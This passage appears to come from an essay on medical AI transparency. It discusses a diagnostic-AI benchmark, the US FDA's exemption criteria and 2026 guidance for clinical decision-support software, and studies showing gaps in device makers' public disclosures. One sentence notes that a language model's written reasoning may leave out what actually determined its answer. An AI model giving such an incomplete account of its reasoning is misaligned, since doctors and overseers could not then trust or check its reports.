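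The physicians were at a disadvantage. Park's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor", 2026) relays the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients, which a planned hospital study may help to do. The study compared the system with generalists but did not test a transparent alternative, so it does not show how much performance a transparent system would lose. But London's argument is strongest here, because no scorecard or additive model can work through such a case.

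Doctors can also check a diagnosis more easily than a risk estimate. If the system suggests a rare infection, a laboratory test may confirm it, regardless of how the system produced the suggestion. The pneumonia team had no such test for a prediction that a patient would be safe at home. The simulated panel's discussion is readable, but like other reasoning written by language models, it may omit what determined the answer.

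### The American test for software advice

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the basis of software's advice helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
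- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for them, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that does not meet the criteria for exemption from device regulation is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it. A program that analyzes X-rays is a device no matter how clear its explanations are.

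The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) describes how developers can meet the last criterion. They should state the software's purpose and intended patients, list its inputs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the doctor would not have time to review this information.

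Most of this is information about data and performance, which a developer can supply for a black box. But the FDA also wants doctors to see how the software's logic applied to the patient. One of its examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails because doctors cannot tell which information it took from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent and varied enough, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer with a black box would need a post hoc method to identify those variables. The guidance suggests usability testing in some cases but includes no test of whether the variables listed are in fact the most influential.

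The 2026 version is looser in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a note on the first January version, the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte expects more products to reach the market without FDA review. The doctor's own review is more important for products the FDA has not reviewed.

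The pneumonia model would be a borderline case for FDA regulation today. It uses facts from the medical record, including X-ray findings that a person has already interpreted. The FDA would not regulate a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, for use in planning, but would regulate one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia seems closer to the second. Whether or not the FDA regulated the model, the recommended description of the data could have helped. Even without seeing the model's rules, a doctor who read that it was trained only on hospital patients might have asked how it could predict who would be safe at home.

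### What device makers disclose

For software that does count as a device, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. These guiding principles define transparency as how clearly the maker communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A network that nobody can follow can therefore count as transparent if its maker communicates this information clearly, and a five-line scorecard would fall short if its test results were not published.

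Device makers have often failed to meet even this standard in public documents. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 126 reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the evaluation. No test at more than one site was reported in 93, and 59 gave no sample size. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported participants' race or ethnicity, and about 82% did not give their ages.

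A 2025 study, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored about 1,000 summaries on what they disclosed about the model, its data and its performance. The average was 3.3 points out of 17.

These studies measure publicly available information, and the FDA may have received much more from the makers. But a hospital choosing a device often has little other information unless it asks the maker directly. Without the patients' ages or the number of test sites, it cannot judge whether the reported accuracy applies to its own patients. London's argument for relying on validation depends on somebody being able to make that judgement.
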